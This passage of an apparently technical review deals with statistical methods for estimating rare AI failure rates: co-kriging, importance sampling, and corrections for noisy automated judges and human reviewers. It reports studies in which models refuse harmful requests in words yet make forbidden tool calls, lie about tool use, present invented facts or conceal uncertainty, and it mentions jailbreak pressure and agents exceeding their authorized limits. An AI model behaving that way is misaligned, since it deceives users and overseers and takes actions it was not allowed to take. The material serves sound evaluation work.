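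Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the discrepancy. In co-kriging, the variance of a prediction is the squared scale times the variance of the cheap prediction, plus the variance of the discrepancy. *Kriging-based sequential design strategies using fast cross-validation techniques* (2012) uses this split to work out how much each level contributes to the error. The calculation above treated the cheap score as exact. If it came from about 630 cheap runs of the scenario, which cost $63, its standard deviation would be around 0.3:

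| | Variance from the cheap score | Variance from the discrepancy | 95% range for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 630 cheap runs | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.4–9.9% |
| 6,300 cheap runs | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.4–9.0% |
| 630 cheap runs, half the uncertainty about the discrepancy | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.7–5.3% |

The evaluator would need about 240 expensive runs of this one scenario, or $12,000, to halve the discrepancy's standard deviation. It takes this many because the information each run gives about the log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p), which is only 0.019 at a failure rate of 2%. The evaluator hopes to estimate the discrepancy from similar scenarios instead.

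### Averaging over the population

To estimate the overall failure rate, the evaluator draws M scenarios at random from the population, predicts each one's failure rate and averages the predictions. Each prediction should be the average over the scenario's distribution (2.7% here), not the central estimate. Using central estimates for a population of scenarios like this one would make the overall estimate about a quarter too low.

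The variance of the overall estimate includes the covariance between every pair of predictions:

(1/M²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov[p(xᵢ), p(xⱼ)]

Suppose 1,000 scenarios all have the values in the example. If their discrepancies are independent, the errors mostly cancel and the 95% range for the overall rate is about 2.5–2.8%. If one shared error affects all of them, perhaps because the model behaves more cautiously in every chat test, the range is still 0.4–8.9%, and predicting more scenarios wouldn't narrow it. Real evaluations probably fall between these extremes. The range depends heavily on the length scale of the discrepancy, which is hard to estimate from a few paired runs.

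### Choosing the next expensive run

A Gaussian process gives an uncertainty for every prediction, which the evaluator can use to decide what to run next. For graded outcomes, the most informative cases usually lie near the boundary between success and failure. Chaudhuri and Willcox explain that a cheap model may be enough to classify most inputs as clearly safe or clearly failed, so that only inputs in a narrow region need expensive runs.

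Cole, Gramacy and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability*, choose the case with the highest entropy:

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

Here q is the predicted probability that the case lies on the failure side of the boundary. Entropy peaks at 0.69 when q is 50% and falls to 0.10 when q is 2%. A case can have high entropy because its predicted score is near the threshold or because no similar case has been run. The method therefore explores unfamiliar regions and also refines the boundary it has already found.

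A test of the method used a function of three inputs with six separate failure regions, which together made up about 1 in 1,000 of the inputs. With 200 runs spread evenly over the inputs, the fitted model often missed some of the regions. When the method chose 170 of the 200 runs by entropy, the fitted model identified most of the failures.

*CAMERA* (Renganathan, Rao and Navon, 2022), a method for aerospace reliability, chooses both which case to simulate and how realistic the simulation should be. It scores each combination by how much it is expected to help locate the failure boundary of the most realistic simulation, divided by the computation it takes. It therefore chooses a slower simulation only when the expected gain in information is proportionate to the extra computation. Unlike Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, it treats realism as an extra input to a single Gaussian process, so it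 doesn't have to learn a separate discrepancy for each level.

On one test function, CAMERA located the boundary about as well as a version that used only the most realistic level, with 45% less compute. On another, it did visibly better with a little over half the compute. Only about a quarter of its runs on the test functions were at the most realistic level. The researchers also estimated how often the stress in a turbine blade would exceed a limit, which happened for 0.42% of inputs. The coarsest simulation never crossed that limit, so using it alone would have given a failure rate of zero. Its results still rose and fell with those of the finest simulation, and CAMERA used the finest for only about 20% of its runs. With the same compute, CAMERA generally matched or beat the version that used only the finest simulation, although its final error was slightly larger.

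Both methods assume that running a case twice gives the same result, so a case's entropy drops to zero once the simulator has run it, and the method chooses other cases. But a language model might fail on a task in half of its runs. If the evaluator used the same formula with q as the chance that the next run fails, the task's entropy would stay at its maximum and the method would keep choosing it. The evaluator should instead choose tasks whose failure rates are uncertain, giving more weight to common kinds of task.

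The discrepancy is easier to estimate on tasks that fail about half the time. Halving the uncertainty about it takes about 19 expensive runs at a failure rate of 50%, compared with 240 at 2%. But this helps with safer tasks only if their discrepancy is similar. There is also no boundary to find if every task has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of failure.

### Using the fitted model only to propose cases

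The range of 0.4–8.9% is valid only if the scale is constant and the discrepancy is smooth and roughly normal. Peherstorfer and colleagues warn that when engineers simply replace an expensive model with a cheap one, the accuracy of the result is typically unknown. Reporting the average of a fitted model's predictions as the failure rate has the same problem.

The usual solution is to use the fitted model only to propose cases for importance sampling. A poor fit then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every case has some chance of being selected.

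Cole and colleagues did this with 1,000 expensive runs of a function with six inputs and a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000. They used half the runs to fit the model and half to estimate the failure rate. Over 30 repetitions, the estimates were centered on the true rate. Plain counting with 1,000 runs would find no failures 99% of the time. When they fitted the model to evenly spread runs instead, it predicted few failures or none, and many of the estimates were zero.

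To guard against this, they can treat a case as a possible failure if its predicted score plus 1.645 standard deviations crosses the threshold. In the worked scenario, this rule would raise the failure rate used for sampling from 2% to 7%. It often fixed the problem for the poorly fitted models, but made little difference when the fit near the boundary was already good.

They then applied the method to a NASA spacesuit, simulating the impact of a rock on its hard upper torso. Each simulation took 18 hours on 10 processor cores. Using 200 runs to fit the model and 250 for the estimate gave a narrower confidence interval than 2,500 ordinary random runs.

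The 200 fitting runs didn't count toward the estimate, because most of them weren't random draws with known probabilities. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) uses the same expensive runs to fit the model and to estimate the failure rate. The method draws each new case from a mixture of the predicted failure region and the original distribution, refits the model and repeats. Because some draws always come from the original distribution, it will eventually sample isolated failure regions that the fitted model has missed, but a small budget may run out first.

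### Prompts have no natural distance

No published study appears to have applied co-kriging itself to rare failures of language models, and there are several reasons to expect difficulty.

Engineers' inputs are usually numbers, such as loads or speeds, so the distance between two inputs has a clear meaning. The distance between prompts is usually measured with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. But prompts with similar meanings can have very different risks. In Angell and colleagues' tests, the rewording that raised Phi-4's probability of failure from about 1 in a million to 19% was a jump of 12 in log-odds, about 15 times the standard deviation of the discrepancy in the worked scenario. A Gaussian process with a long length scale would smooth over such a jump, while with a short one, neighboring prompts would add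 almost nothing to its predictions.

Letting the scale factor vary between scenarios doesn't necessarily help. *Bayesian analysis of multifidelity computer models with local features* (2019) points out that one common way of doing so can't represent sudden changes. Co-kriging also assumes that the cheap and expensive scores are jointly normal. This implies that their agreement fades at the extremes, even if a shared cause makes them agree there.

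The closest work on language models is ProEval, a Google DeepMind method that uses a Gaussian process without a cheap measurement of the same case. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, predict how a model will do on each question either from embeddings or from other models' results on the same questions. They then choose the questions that most reduce the uncertainty about the average. With a budget of 1% of each benchmark, these were the average errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentage points:

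| | StrategyQA (reasoning) | DICES (safety ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 6.2 | 10.0 |
| Unmodified embeddings | 12.8 | 17.8 |
| Embeddings tuned on past results | 2.2 | 25.3 |
| Other models' results | 1.1 | 6.7 |

Models' past results were a much better guide to the similarity between questions than the questions' text, but those results have to come from similar models. Using results from unsuitable models increased the error by up to 100 times.

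Huang and colleagues needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than other methods to get within one percentage point of the true error rate, on the benchmarks where they compared sample sizes. That precision is useful for a model that gets 20% of questions wrong, but it is too coarse for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, where an estimate of zero would also be within one point. They also treat yes-or-no scores as normally distributed, because this makes the calculations exact. When they tried a Gaussian process designed for yes-or-no outcomes, its error on StrategyQA was 16.5 percentage points, worse than random sampling.

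*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies a problem closer to rare failures, which is how to predict which prompts will fail only when run many more times. It runs each prompt five times, then bases its predictions on embeddings, wording and the results of similar prompts. But its failure labels come from an automated judge that agreed with people on only 80% of responses, so some apparent failures are the judge's mistakes.

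Small counts are probably the biggest obstacle. In the two-phase design for the hypothetical model, 1,800 expensive runs produced about 22 failures, enough to estimate one overall discrepancy in log-odds with a standard error of about 0.2. If the discrepancy differs between ten equally common kinds of task, each kind has about two failures and its standard error rises to about 0.7, only slightly below the 0.8 in the worked scenario.

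Co-kriging seems more promising when tasks come from a template with adjustable settings, such as the number of files or how many times a tool denies permission, and reviewers grade how close the model came to failing. Distances between tasks are then meaningful, and even harmless runs help estimate the discrepancy between the cheap and expensive evaluations. The evaluator would still have to check whether failures vary smoothly with those settings.

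### Pooling cheap graders through shared skills

A related approach avoids distances between prompts altogether. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, learn which prompts are alike from the pattern of scores that many cheap graders give to several models. They score model i on prompt j, as seen by grader k, as

Σᵣ (skill r of model i) × (demand of prompt j for skill r) × (weight that grader k gives to skill r)

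The sum runs over ten hidden skills. This is a tensor factorization, which breaks a three-way table of models, prompts and graders into a few columns of numbers for the models, a few for the prompts and a few for the graders. A logistic formula turns the scores into a probability for each possible rating.

The researchers first use the cheap ratings to fit every parameter except those for the human rater. They then hold those parameters fixed and use the human labels to estimate only the cutoffs between ratings and the ten weights that people give to the skills. This takes relatively few labels because there are so few unknowns. As in co-kriging, the cheap data provide a general pattern, which the trusted data then correct. But the correction can only reweight skills that the cheap graders already respond to. If people notice a kind of harm that no cheap grader reacts to, the model has no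 separate discrepancy term to capture it. An optional final step adjusts all the parameters to the human labels, but this invalidates the method's confidence intervals.

The researchers tested the method on one benchmark of image-generation prompts and two of chatbot tasks, with between 8 and 24 cheap graders for each. It predicted human ratings better than methods that used no cheap graders. On the two benchmarks with predefined categories, 10% of the human labels were enough to tell several models apart within individual categories. The method could also predict a new model's average rating fairly well without any human labels for that model.

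The confidence intervals ignore any error in what was learned from the cheap ratings, which is reasonable only if those ratings are plentiful and the assumed structure is correct. Also, all three benchmarks measured quality or preference, where every label is informative. One had 2,780 human labels, so the 10% sample contained 278. If those labels instead recorded a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses, about three quarters of samples of that size would contain no failures, and there would be nothing to fit the human weights to.

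## Correcting for graders that miss failures or raise false alarms

Developers often grade most of a model's runs with an automated judge and have people review only a few. If they know how often the judge misses failures and how often it flags harmless cases, they can estimate the true failure rate from the share of runs it flags. When failures are rare, though, they need to know the judge's false-alarm rate very precisely.

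### From flags to failures

Let p be the failure rate, s the grader's sensitivity and r its false-alarm rate. The grader flags a share s of the failures and a share r of the harmless cases, so the share of all cases that it flags is

f = s × p + r × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (f − r) / (s − r)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Fiedler calls its denominator J. If J is zero, the grader flags failures and harmless cases at the same rate, so its flags contain no information about the failure rate.

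When the ten-cent probe is the only grader, the flagged share is 1.079%, about eleven times the true failure rate. Subtracting the 1% false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.79 recovers the true rate of 0.1%. If the evaluator somehow knew both error rates exactly, a million probes would give a relative standard error of 13%, compared with 71% for spending the same $100,000 on expensive runs.

The difficulty is that the flagged share barely changes with the failure rate once failures are rare:

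| True failure rate | Share flagged | Flagged share divided by true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.8% | 0.84 |
| 5% | 4.95% | 0.99 |
| 1% | 1.79% | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.08% | 10.8 |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 101 |

The relative error of the flagged share is approximately r/p − (1 − s), where p is the true failure rate, r is the share of non-failures the grader flags, and s is the share of failures it catches. Missed failures can lower the measured rate by at most 100%, but the relative error from false alarms grows without limit as p shrinks. For this probe, the two kinds of error cancel at a failure rate of about 4.8%, and below that the flagged share overstates the failure rate.

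### Learning the false-alarm rate

Suppose the evaluator estimates the false-alarm rate by running the probe on 2,000 cases known to be harmless. The probe will flag about 20 of them, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The corrected failure rate is 0.42% if it flags 15 and −0.22% if it flags 25.

Dobi and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected estimate:

{ Var(f) + p² × Var(s) + (1 − p)² × Var(r) } / (s − r)²

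Each variance in the braces is that of the estimated quantity. For the hypothetical probe, the three sources contribute very different amounts:

| Quantity | Estimated from | Contribution to the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 1,000,000 probes | 0.013 percentage points |
| Sensitivity | 50 known failures | 0.007 percentage points |
| False-alarm rate | 2,000 harmless cases | 0.28 percentage points |

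The total standard error is about 0.28 percentage points, almost three times the true failure rate. Reducing the false-alarm rate's contribution alone to a tenth of the failure rate would take about 1.6 million harmless cases. Counting failures directly would get the total standard error that low with only 100,000 expensive runs, so the correction isn't worth using if confirming that each case is harmless takes an expensive run. Tasks that give the model no opportunity to fail wouldn't need this confirmation, but the probe probably raises fewer false alarms on them than on realistic tasks.

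Researchers usually report a negative estimate as zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when correcting a language model's judgments of whether pairs of review comments were similar. The model had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any measured share of similar pairs below 3.2% became an estimate of zero. In the hypothetical evaluation, more than a third of studies would report zero under this rule, but enough of the others would report too high a rate that the average estimate would be about 0.17%. The paper's confidence intervals do include the uncertainty in the error rates, because they come from repeatedly redrawing the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate as well as the data.

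### When to apply the correction

Pinterest faces the same problem because a language model labels the content in its daily samples. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. With a sensitivity of 90%, the measured rate is 90% too high. They therefore tune the model's instructions to minimize false alarms while keeping sensitivity above a set level, and they spend most of their validation budget on harmless items.

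Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the difference between the language model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. The hypothetical probe's false-alarm rate is 93% of its measured rate. It would fall below Pinterest's threshold only if the probe flagged no more than about 1 harmless case in 11,000. The rule shows when a correction is necessary, but the corrected rate may still be too imprecise to use.

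The grader's error rates also have to be measured on cases that represent those in the main estimate. If a grader makes more mistakes on popular or risky content, its average error rate on a conveniently chosen test set will not reflect how much its mistakes affect the estimate. Pinterest has people check a random part of the daily sample and weights the results as in the main estimate. People evaluating AI models should do the same if, for example, their grader makes more mistakes on long agent runs than on short ones.

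*ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within authorized limits, is more cautious in handling a judge that flags too many violations. Its main results are a lower bound, which counts only violations that programs can verify, and an uncorrected estimate that adds the judge's flags. It corrects for the judge's errors only in a sensitivity analysis, using error rates from a pilot audit. This seems sensible when the audit is small, since readers can see how much the result depends on it.

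### A judge that missed four defects in five

Some judges miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, using test conversations of five to nine customer turns. An automated check decided whether each conversation passed. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the check had caught two of them. In another batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, while reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Pooled across several batches, the check's sensitivity was about 18%.

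The language model behind the check had detected many of the defects. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, including 114 about order confirmation or the contents of the cart. But it could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalized its replies, and it filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. None of the notes affected the final verdict, because the software marked a conversation as failed only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. An evaluator who estimated the whole system's sensitivity from the notes would therefore greatly overestimate it.

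If such a system flags some cases, the correction can at least show roughly how common failures are. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a 10% flag rate would imply a true rate of 29–56%, assuming a sensitivity of 18–22% and a false-alarm rate of 0–5%. They call this an order-of-magnitude illustration because they had not measured the false-alarm rate, and their sensitivity figure was based on recurring problems instead of individual turns.

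If the grader flags nothing, f is zero and the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative, whatever the true rate. When the grader's sensitivity is known to be high, the rule of three still gives a useful upper limit on the failure rate. But here the check had caught none of 23 defects, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from zero to about 13%. If it flagged none of 100 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 23% at a sensitivity of 13%, and every conversation could contain a defect at a sensitivity of 3%. Only human review of the conversations, or a test of the check on known defects, can narrow the range of possible failure rates.

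A grader that misses failures but raises almost no false alarms can still be useful for comparisons. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) treats its measured rate of state-aligned answers, 10.91%, as a lower bound because the judge missed many of them. If the judge misses the same share in two groups of answers, that share cancels out of the ratio between their rates. However, even the better of the two judges in the paper's validation wrongly flagged 1 trial in 200. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, false alarms at that level would outnumber the failures and make two models' failure rates look much closer than they are. Halving the hypothetical model's failure rate, for example, would reduce the flagged share by only 4%.

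### Comparing the corrections

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares Rogan–Gladen with prediction-powered inference and maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood finds the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that together make the observed labels and flags most probable. The paper proves that in large samples, Rogan–Gladen is the least precise of the three unless the judge is perfect. Maximum likelihood is as precise as prediction-powered inference with the best coefficient λ.

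Applying their formulas to the hypothetical model, with 2,000 random paired runs and unlimited probes, gives:

| Method | Variance relative to counting | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Counting failures | 1 | 71% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 16 | about 280% |
| Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 | 10 | 225% |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ, or maximum likelihood | 0.94 | 69% |

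Rogan–Gladen does so badly because it uses the paired runs only to estimate the probe's error rates. It does not use the number of failures among those runs, which is their most direct evidence of the failure rate.

The researchers also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, estimating how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. They used about 40 to 50 human votes per comparison and had GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% confidence intervals were 0.76–0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to rule out much. They were 0.35–0.44 wide with λ fixed at 1, and 0.27–0.30 with a tuned λ or maximum likelihood. The human votes alone would give an interval no wider than about 0.26 by the usual formula, so these weak judges seem to have added little even to the best methods. The paper's simulations covered only true rates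 between 10% and 90%.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, modify maximum likelihood to keep the judge's error rates within plausible limits. Their constrained version works in three steps:

1. Use the human labels to calculate a 75% credible interval for the judge's sensitivity and another for its false-alarm rate.
2. Search for the most probable failure rate and error rates, allowing only error rates inside those intervals.
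3. If the judge gives confidence scores, repeat this separately for cases with low, medium and high confidence, then average the results by each group's share of the cases.

The constraints add a little bias but reduce variance. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the first two steps reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the other methods, and all three steps together reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

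These results don't extend to rare failures. In a simulation with a true failure rate of 1%, a judge with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, and 100 human labels, the constrained estimate averaged 1.8%. Its root mean squared error was nearly 8 percentage points, compared with 1 point for counting failures in the 100 labels. Since the average was only 1.8%, a few of the 1,000 repetitions must have given very high estimates. Shen and colleagues note that the data only weakly determine the answer when the human sample contains few failures. They also show that a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate shifts the estimate (1 − p)/p times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity, where p is the true failure rate. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that ratio is 999.

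Rogan–Gladen therefore offers little to an evaluator who has expensive runs on the model under test. Its advantage is that it can use error rates measured on a different model.

### Borrowing error rates from another model

Suppose a developer measured a grader's sensitivity s₀ and false-alarm rate r₀ on an older model and uses them to correct the flagged share of a new one. If the grader's true error rates on the new model are s and r, a formula from Fiedler gives the resulting bias:

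{ p × (s − s₀) + (1 − p) × (r − r₀) } / (s₀ − r₀)

If the hypothetical probe's sensitivity drops from 80% to 60% on the new model, the estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.075%. If its false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, the estimate more than doubles, to 0.23%. A developer who saw only the increase in flags could not tell whether the new model was more dangerous or just wrote in a style the probe was more likely to flag.

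A grader's error rates carry over from one model to another if its verdict depends only on whether the case is a failure, not on which model produced it. This is most plausible when the two models do the same tasks, fail in similar ways and produce output in the same format. Comparing J between the models can reveal large changes in the error rates, but it is not sensitive enough for rare failures, because a change of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would not show up in most estimates of J.

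In an example with common outcomes, Fiedler compares two models whose true accuracies on mathematics questions differed by 0.3 percentage points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the confidence interval for the difference in J included zero, so using the same error rates for both models looked acceptable. But the corrected comparison put the slightly better model 8.9 points behind (95% interval 3.0 to 15.6). On the biology questions described earlier, the correction turned a true lead of 4.8 points into a deficit of 33 points.

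Prediction-powered inference has the same problem. Fiedler shows that when the method's labels come from a different model, the only λ that removes the bias is 1/(s₀ − r₀), which makes the formula identical to Rogan–Gladen.

For rare failures, borrowing a grader's error rates from another model is reasonable mainly when the false-alarm rate is far below the failure rate on both models. A program that checks system logs for deleted files might raise a false alarm once in 100,000 harmless runs. If that rate doubled on the new model, it would add only about 1% to an estimated failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

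### Errors in human labels

All these corrections assume that the trusted labels are right, but human reviewers also make mistakes. If reviewers catch every failure but wrongly report a failure in 0.05% of harmless runs, a true failure rate of 0.1% becomes a measured rate of about 0.15%. The estimate would converge on that figure as reviewers labeled more runs, even with prediction-powered inference, which treats their labels as the truth.

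Such errors are especially harmful when a few runs carry large weights. In the earlier two-phase design, each of the 1,499 expensive runs on unflagged cases represents 66 cases. On average, these runs would contain about 0.3 real failures, but reviewers would wrongly label another 0.75 runs as failures, so most of the apparent missed failures would be reviewers' mistakes.

The assumed error rate of 0.05% may be too low. Dobi and colleagues tested human reviewers on two Pinterest policies, using experts' labels as the standard. Majority votes of three reviewers had a lower false-alarm rate than single reviews, by 1.9 percentage points on one policy and 1.3 on the other, so single reviewers must have wrongly flagged at least those shares of the harmless test items. Those items may have been harder to judge than typical content, but even a twentieth of that error rate would seriously distort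 an estimated failure rate of 0.1%.

Human reviewers also miss failures. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations without seeing the automated judge's scores. One flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but mostly on ones where neither found a defect. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one person had missed, so a single reviewer's count was probably too low.

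### Reviewing the positives again

Reviewers report few failures, so checking each one again takes little work. Zhang and colleagues did this for another batch, where reviewers flagged 147 suspected problems. A second reviewer, told to try to refute each one, confirmed 85 and explicitly rejected 22.

This removes false alarms but can't recover failures that the first reviewer missed, and the second reviewer may reject some real ones. Suppose each reviewer has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, and that their mistakes are independent. With a true failure rate of 0.1%, different rules give these results:

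| Rule for counting a failure | Overall sensitivity | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reports it | 90% | 0.14% |
| A second reviewer must confirm it | 81% | 0.081% |
| At least one of two further reviewers must confirm it | 89% | 0.089% |

Requiring a second reviewer's agreement turns an estimate that is 40% too high into one that is 19% too low. Requiring agreement from at least one of two further reviewers removes nearly all the false alarms while losing few real failures. In practice, reviewers' mistakes won't be independent, because the same borderline cases will confuse several people. Pinterest's experts find that most of the language model's false alarms are close to the policy's limits.

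To find missed failures, evaluators also have to review some negatives again. In the two-phase design, about 1 in 130 of the flagged cases that the first reviewer called harmless would be a real failure, compared with about 1 in 10,000 negatives chosen at random, so a purely random sample would be inefficient. Evaluators can instead review all of the flagged negatives again, along with a random sample of the others, and weight any failures they find according to each case's chance of selection. They should mix the positives and negatives and hide the first verdict, so that the second reviewer doesn't just look for reasons to reverse it.

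The rules for repeat review should also be the same for every model in a comparison. Dobi and colleagues treat sudden rises in the measured rate as suspect and send the most influential positives to experts before accepting them. This is a reasonable way to investigate an alarm, but rechecking only a new model's failures would bias a comparison. If two models both fail on 0.1% of tasks and reviewers wrongly report failures on another 0.05%, removing the false reports from only one model's results would make its measured failure rate a third lower than the other's.

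## Where chat tests, simulations and recognizable tests mislead

Even a perfect grader can only judge what a model did in the test, and the model may behave differently in real use. Several groups have compared results from cheap and realistic tests, mostly in 2026, and found that they often agree poorly.

### From chat to action

The cheapest way to test an agent is to ask it for something harmful in chat and see whether it refuses. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether such refusals carry over once the model has tools. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three versions. The first was a plain chat message. The second gave the model tools, such as those for making wire transfers or retrieving patient records. The third added the kind of pressure found in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety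 training. A program then checked every tool call against a list of 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or leaving out a required authorization.

All five models made unsafe calls on requests that they had refused in chat. These are the results with tools but without the extra pressure:

| Model | Refused in chat | Made an unsafe call | Unsafe calls after refusing in chat | Unsafe calls after not refusing in chat | Correlation across requests |
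|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% | 0.09 |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% | 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% | 0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% | 0.12 |

The last two columns follow from the paper's other figures. The correlation is between not refusing in chat and making an unsafe tool call.

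Refusal rates don't rank these models by safety. Llama and Qwen refuse equally often, but Qwen makes nearly twice as many unsafe calls. Command R refuses less often than either and makes the fewest unsafe calls.

Agreement within each model is also weak. The highest correlation is 0.24, which squares to 6%, so using chat refusals as a control variate would save at most about one tool run in 18. These failures are common, so rarity doesn't explain the weak correlation. For Qwen, 72% of unsafe calls came on requests it had refused in chat, so the chat test would have a sensitivity of 28% as a probe.

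Command R's rate is low partly because it seldom uses tools. It called one on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called one on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. If its developer trained it to use tools more readily, its unsafe calls could become much more common without any change in how it answers in chat.

Part of the gap may come from the wording. The chat prompts didn't mention tools, while the other versions named specific ones, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of having tools from that of the new wording. The experiment also recorded the tool calls without executing them, and the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The program wrongly reported a violation on only 1.4–3.4% of harmless requests, which is too rare to explain the results.

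Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found a related problem when they compared written replies with tool calls from the same runs. They tested six models that were at the frontier in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In one run, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried clinical data and exported a document with forbidden settings. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7%. Even when the system prompt stressed safety, the six models together refused in words but attempted a forbidden call in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs.

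This problem is easy to fix, because a program can read the tool calls as well as the reply. The whole experiment, with 17,420 usable runs, cost about $120. The system prompt's large effect is a harder problem. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the safety prompt and in 16% with the prompt that encouraged tool use. If an evaluator shortens or rewrites the system prompt for a cheap version of a task, the change could easily affect the results more than the difference between two models.

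Looking only at tool calls can also be misleading. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open models harmful requests and a tool for retrieving a web page. Mistral 7B called the tool on only 8% of the requests, but it often answered without the tool, and in total it gave harmful answers to 67% of the requests.

A test that includes tools may still be too easy. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the same harmful tasks in two simulated settings. In the easier one, the agent was told which tool to use at each step, and in the more realistic one, it had to choose from 53 tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more often than DeepSeek-V3.1 in the easier setting (78% against 63%) but less often in the more realistic one (39% against 57%). Some agents also seemed safer on longer tasks, apparently because they couldn't complete them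 and the benchmark counted these failures as refusals. A more capable successor might complete those tasks.

### From simulation to deployment

OpenAI's deployment forecasts use much more realistic test conversations. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave in ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues had it write the next reply in real conversations between users and GPT-5.2. After GPT-5.4 was released, they checked the forecasts against about 700,000 of its conversations with users. The method replaces only one reply, so it can't fully capture how a user and the new model would influence each other over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

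The study compared forecasts and real rates for 20 kinds of misbehavior in each of three releases. On a logarithmic scale, the 60 pairs had a correlation of 0.91. When a behavior's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI's older safety tests, which reuse prompts that had previously caused misbehavior, cover only some of these behaviors. For the 13 large changes where both methods could make a prediction, the simulation's predictions were correct on 12 and the older tests' on 7.

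The correlation of 0.91 across categories is less impressive than it sounds. It is high largely because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. For example, all these models conceal uncertainty far more often than they produce extremist content. The correlation would be 1 even if every forecast were exactly a tenth of the true rate. For GPT-5.4 alone, the paper's figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The typical errors are also nearly equal, at factors of about 1.75 and 1.80.

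The researchers had registered this comparison in advance as their main test, and the simulation did not pass it (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors but slightly worse on average. These four behaviors had the largest effects on the result, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
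|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |

The simulation predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it also predicted large changes in two behaviors whose rates barely moved. Its estimates had smaller errors than last period's rates for 8 of the 11 behaviors that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one. Developers most need to know about such differences, but they can't tell in advance whether there will be any.

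The team registered a first set of forecasts in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a new set in April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the real results. They later corrected two mistakes in the baselines, which made the simulation look slightly worse by comparison.

### Where the forecast errors came from

The worst forecast was for the third behavior in the table, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. It was 21 times too low and predicted the wrong direction.

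To find the causes of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. This gives a third rate, which splits the error of a forecast into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (rate on its own conversations, simulated / real rate) × (forecast / rate on its own conversations, simulated)

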